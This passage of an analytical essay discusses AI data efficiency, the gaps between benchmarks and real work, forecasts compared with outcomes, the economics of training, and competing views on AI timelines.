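There were earlier signs of this weakness. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do. But on a more open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

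Companies' own records show an even larger gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with the time horizons implied by their models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizon was 33 times longer than the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google.

If horizons grow 10-fold a year, a 33-fold gap means real work lags about 18 months behind the benchmarks. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so the lag may be getting longer. The comparison also depends on converting scores into task lengths, which adds error to both ratios.

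Low data efficiency could explain part of this gap. A new employee gradually learns how a company works, including many things nobody writes down, but a model starts each conversation without that experience. Vague instructions and the difficulty of checking results could also contribute, and Naam's figures don't separate these causes.

### Problems nobody had solved

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that models don't need human-like data efficiency to do original work. In September 2026, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The models had been trained on far more mathematics than any mathematician could read in a lifetime, but their training data could not have contained the proofs.

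Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that few people expected this. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because of an expected gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

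These results count against the idea that a model can succeed only at tasks for which someone has supplied worked examples. They are weaker evidence about fields other than mathematics. Mathematics has a huge written record, a computer can check a formal proof, and a failed attempt uses only computation. A model that finds a proof after thousands of attempts has still succeeded, but a surgeon or a chief executive can't fail thousands of times before getting something right.

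### How the forecasts fared

Todd also scored numerical forecasts, most of them from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the panel, which includes over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
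|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
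| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old and new trends.

Some forecasts were closer. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and models reached 72.6%. The clearest miss was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

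Even specialists with recent data were too cautious about 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of a working week is near the top of Cotra's range.

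Few forecasts explicitly based on data efficiency or abstraction tests can be checked yet. One that can be checked is the ARC Prize Foundation's. It expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI in unfamiliar games, but this proved wrong within six months of the test's launch. Low scores on such a test were a poor reason to expect slow progress, even on the test itself.

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors provides a rougher check, using a formula in which training compute rises in proportion to the amount of experience needed to judge whether a change to the model helped. If that amount had to match the length of the tasks, a 10-fold yearly rise in task length would require 10 times as much effective compute each year. Fourfold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency would together supply a 12-fold increase, so the long-run rates don't contradict the formula. But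 task lengths also rose quickly in 2025, when training compute hardly grew, which is some evidence that models can apply what they learn on short tasks to longer ones.

### Why wasteful training can pay

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains that companies can tolerate wasteful learning in a model because they pay for the training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. In Patel's example, a person who had to learn programming by reading every public program on GitHub would reach retirement age before becoming competent.

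A small example with invented figures shows when this works. Suppose a person can learn to write a certain insurance report from 20 worked examples, while a model needs 100,000. Experts charge $200 per example, so the model's training data costs $20 million. Each report then costs $42 if a person writes it and $2 if the model does, including checks. If F is the cost of training, h the human cost per report and m the model's cost, the number of reports needed to recover the training cost is

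n = F/(h − m) = $20 million/($42 − $2) = 500,000

If 1,000 companies each need 5,000 reports a year, the savings cover the cost in about five weeks, even though the model is 5,000 times less data-efficient than a person. With only one such company, covering the cost would take a century. If the model became 100 times more data-efficient, the examples would cost $200,000, and the savings from that one company would cover them in a year. Better data efficiency therefore matters mainly in the small market, which would otherwise be too expensive to serve.

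The LessWrong post that disputes the human advantage in data efficiency similarly concludes that AI could automate jobs quickly even if it stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely, because another copy of a trained model costs only the computation to run it. People would keep an advantage in work that changes faster than developers can train a model for it, and in work where collecting data, training and running the model cost more than the wages saved.

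The revenue figures support part of this argument. Customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic $100 billion a year for models that learn very inefficiently, so the models are clearly useful. But the figures don't show whether the companies have recovered what they spent on training.

### The price of covering each skill

Patel reports that companies supplying expert examples and practice environments earn billions of dollars a year, and expects their revenue to reach tens of billions. Spending $10 billion would take a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, so the leading companies can probably afford to buy examples and environments for the most common office tasks.

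Rare skills are harder to cover because, if each skill takes hundreds of experts, as Patel claims, a specialty with only a few dozen practitioners has too few of them, whatever companies pay. Companies may also struggle to keep the benefit of the skills they pay for to themselves, because rivals can train on a finished model's outputs. Patel thinks this is why open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Published research and employees who change companies could also explain the short lag, but any easy copying gives companies less reason to pay for a narrow skill.

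Frequent changes in the work raise the cost further. In the insurance example, suppose the reporting rules change every month and the developer has to replace all 100,000 examples each time. The 1,000 companies would save about $17 million a month, which is less than the $20 million cost of the data. If the rules changed once a year, they would save $200 million between changes. But a model could often follow a new rule after reading it in its prompt, so the problem is limited to changes that take a lot of practice to learn.

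A model might also produce its own training data by writing practice tasks, attempting them and learning from the results. People seldom put this much work into learning a job because only one person benefits, but every copy of a model would benefit from the training. This method should work well wherever the model can tell good results from bad. METR found that none of the AI-designed tests were useful, which suggests that models still can't reliably tell the difference in research.

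Robotics provides better evidence that data needs have held AI back. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, according to Patel, so the hardware can already do much more than its software makes it do. Companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but robots still can't do complex, open-ended work. A remote operator has a lifetime of experience in moving objects, so the comparison doesn't isolate learning ability. But a robotics company still has to supply that experience, and it can't do so by downloading text.

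Waymo's driverless cars show that enough data can sometimes make up for slow learning in the physical world. However, driving is unusual among physical jobs because millions of people do it in roughly the same way, which makes it worth an enormous investment.

Learning on the job may be the clearest remaining test. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) forecasts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the model. A good human employee often improves this much in a month. If agents could too, customers could teach them through ordinary use instead of waiting for a developer to buy data and retrain them.

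### Five views on timelines

Patel expects AI to be very valuable without human-like data efficiency, but to struggle in jobs that regularly bring unfamiliar problems. He counts software engineering among these jobs and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, largely because AI will make them more productive. A model that permanently learned an unfamiliar profession from about as many examples as a human trainee would count more directly against his view than losing that bet would, especially if its developers had used today's methods.

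Patel says companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the data problem. An inefficient learner can still discover an efficient method, just as models that learned mathematics inefficiently have solved open problems, so the plan isn't contradictory, although a reader of his essay called it circular. Small experiments on data efficiency also produce a loss that a computer can measure, which makes them well suited to automated researchers. It is harder to know which gains from small experiments will carry over to large models, and testing that takes a lot of compute.

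Some forecasters think AI researchers of this kind are close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI. The forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one company. Another reason for doubt is Epoch AI's recent test, in which models failed to match a training method devised by humans.

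Byrnes expects human-level AI to come from a different and far more efficient method, possibly one that could train a system on a single consumer gaming chip. This guess rests mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and secondarily on the data gap. Byrnes also argues that brains, unlike language models, keep learning throughout life, plan with a learned model of the world, and don't learn by directly imitating outputs. If Byrnes is right, the trends in this section could give little warning of human-level AI, because one discovery might suddenly let developers train it with far less computation.

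Byrnes's view would look much weaker if language models automated nearly all AI research and then learned new professions on their own, without a fundamentally new method. Evidence that the brain does far more useful computation than Byrnes estimates would specifically undermine the claim about a gaming chip. The LessWrong post argues that training a human-level system will probably take at least 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer chip can supply.

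Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees with Byrnes that current methods lack something fundamental, but concludes that human-level AI isn't close because nobody knows how to supply it. The best argument for this is that there is no prototype that needs only more compute, and steady gains on tasks with plentiful training data don't show that one is coming. But not knowing how to solve a problem is weak evidence about when someone will solve it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a central part of training at every leading company within about a year, so a working prototype could spread just as fast. If agents met the State of AI Report's forecast on a wide range of unfamiliar work, that would be strong evidence against Bouchard's position.

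The LessWrong post takes a middle position, that familiar methods can close most of the gap if developers use enough compute. It predicts that agents will learn models of the world and practise inside them, replay past experience and generate extra training data. The results from Atari and the NanoGPT Slowrun support this, since in both cases researchers got more from scarce data by using more compute. But nobody has built a world model general enough for the range of work language models do. One reader said that calling the problem solved on this basis was like saying transformers were solved 20 years before they were invented.

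If this view is right, progress will be uneven, and superhuman programmers will arrive well before agents that remember and learn from long experience. Another reader expected much larger language models to reach a limited form of human-level AI that still learned deep skills slowly, and so wouldn't lead quickly to superintelligence. The post's argument would fail if large systems that practised inside world models still needed nearly as much real data outside games. A method that cut both data and compute by several orders of magnitude would also count against the argument and in favour of Byrnes.

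The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers the focus on data efficiency a distraction. In a reply to Patel, Lambert compared it to building a career around fixing one's weaknesses instead of using one's strengths, and suggested that matching human learning might take $100 trillion of research. Lambert still wants basic research on the problem, but doesn't think data efficiency determines how fast the best models improve. AI progress since 2024 fits this view well.

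Patel replied that companies are right to keep scaling what works, but that a system combining human-like learning with a machine's speed and ability to copy itself would be far more powerful than current models. Lambert's view would be harder to defend if progress stalled once companies had bought data for the most common kinds of work, or if a small developer with a more data-efficient method overtook rivals with much more compute.
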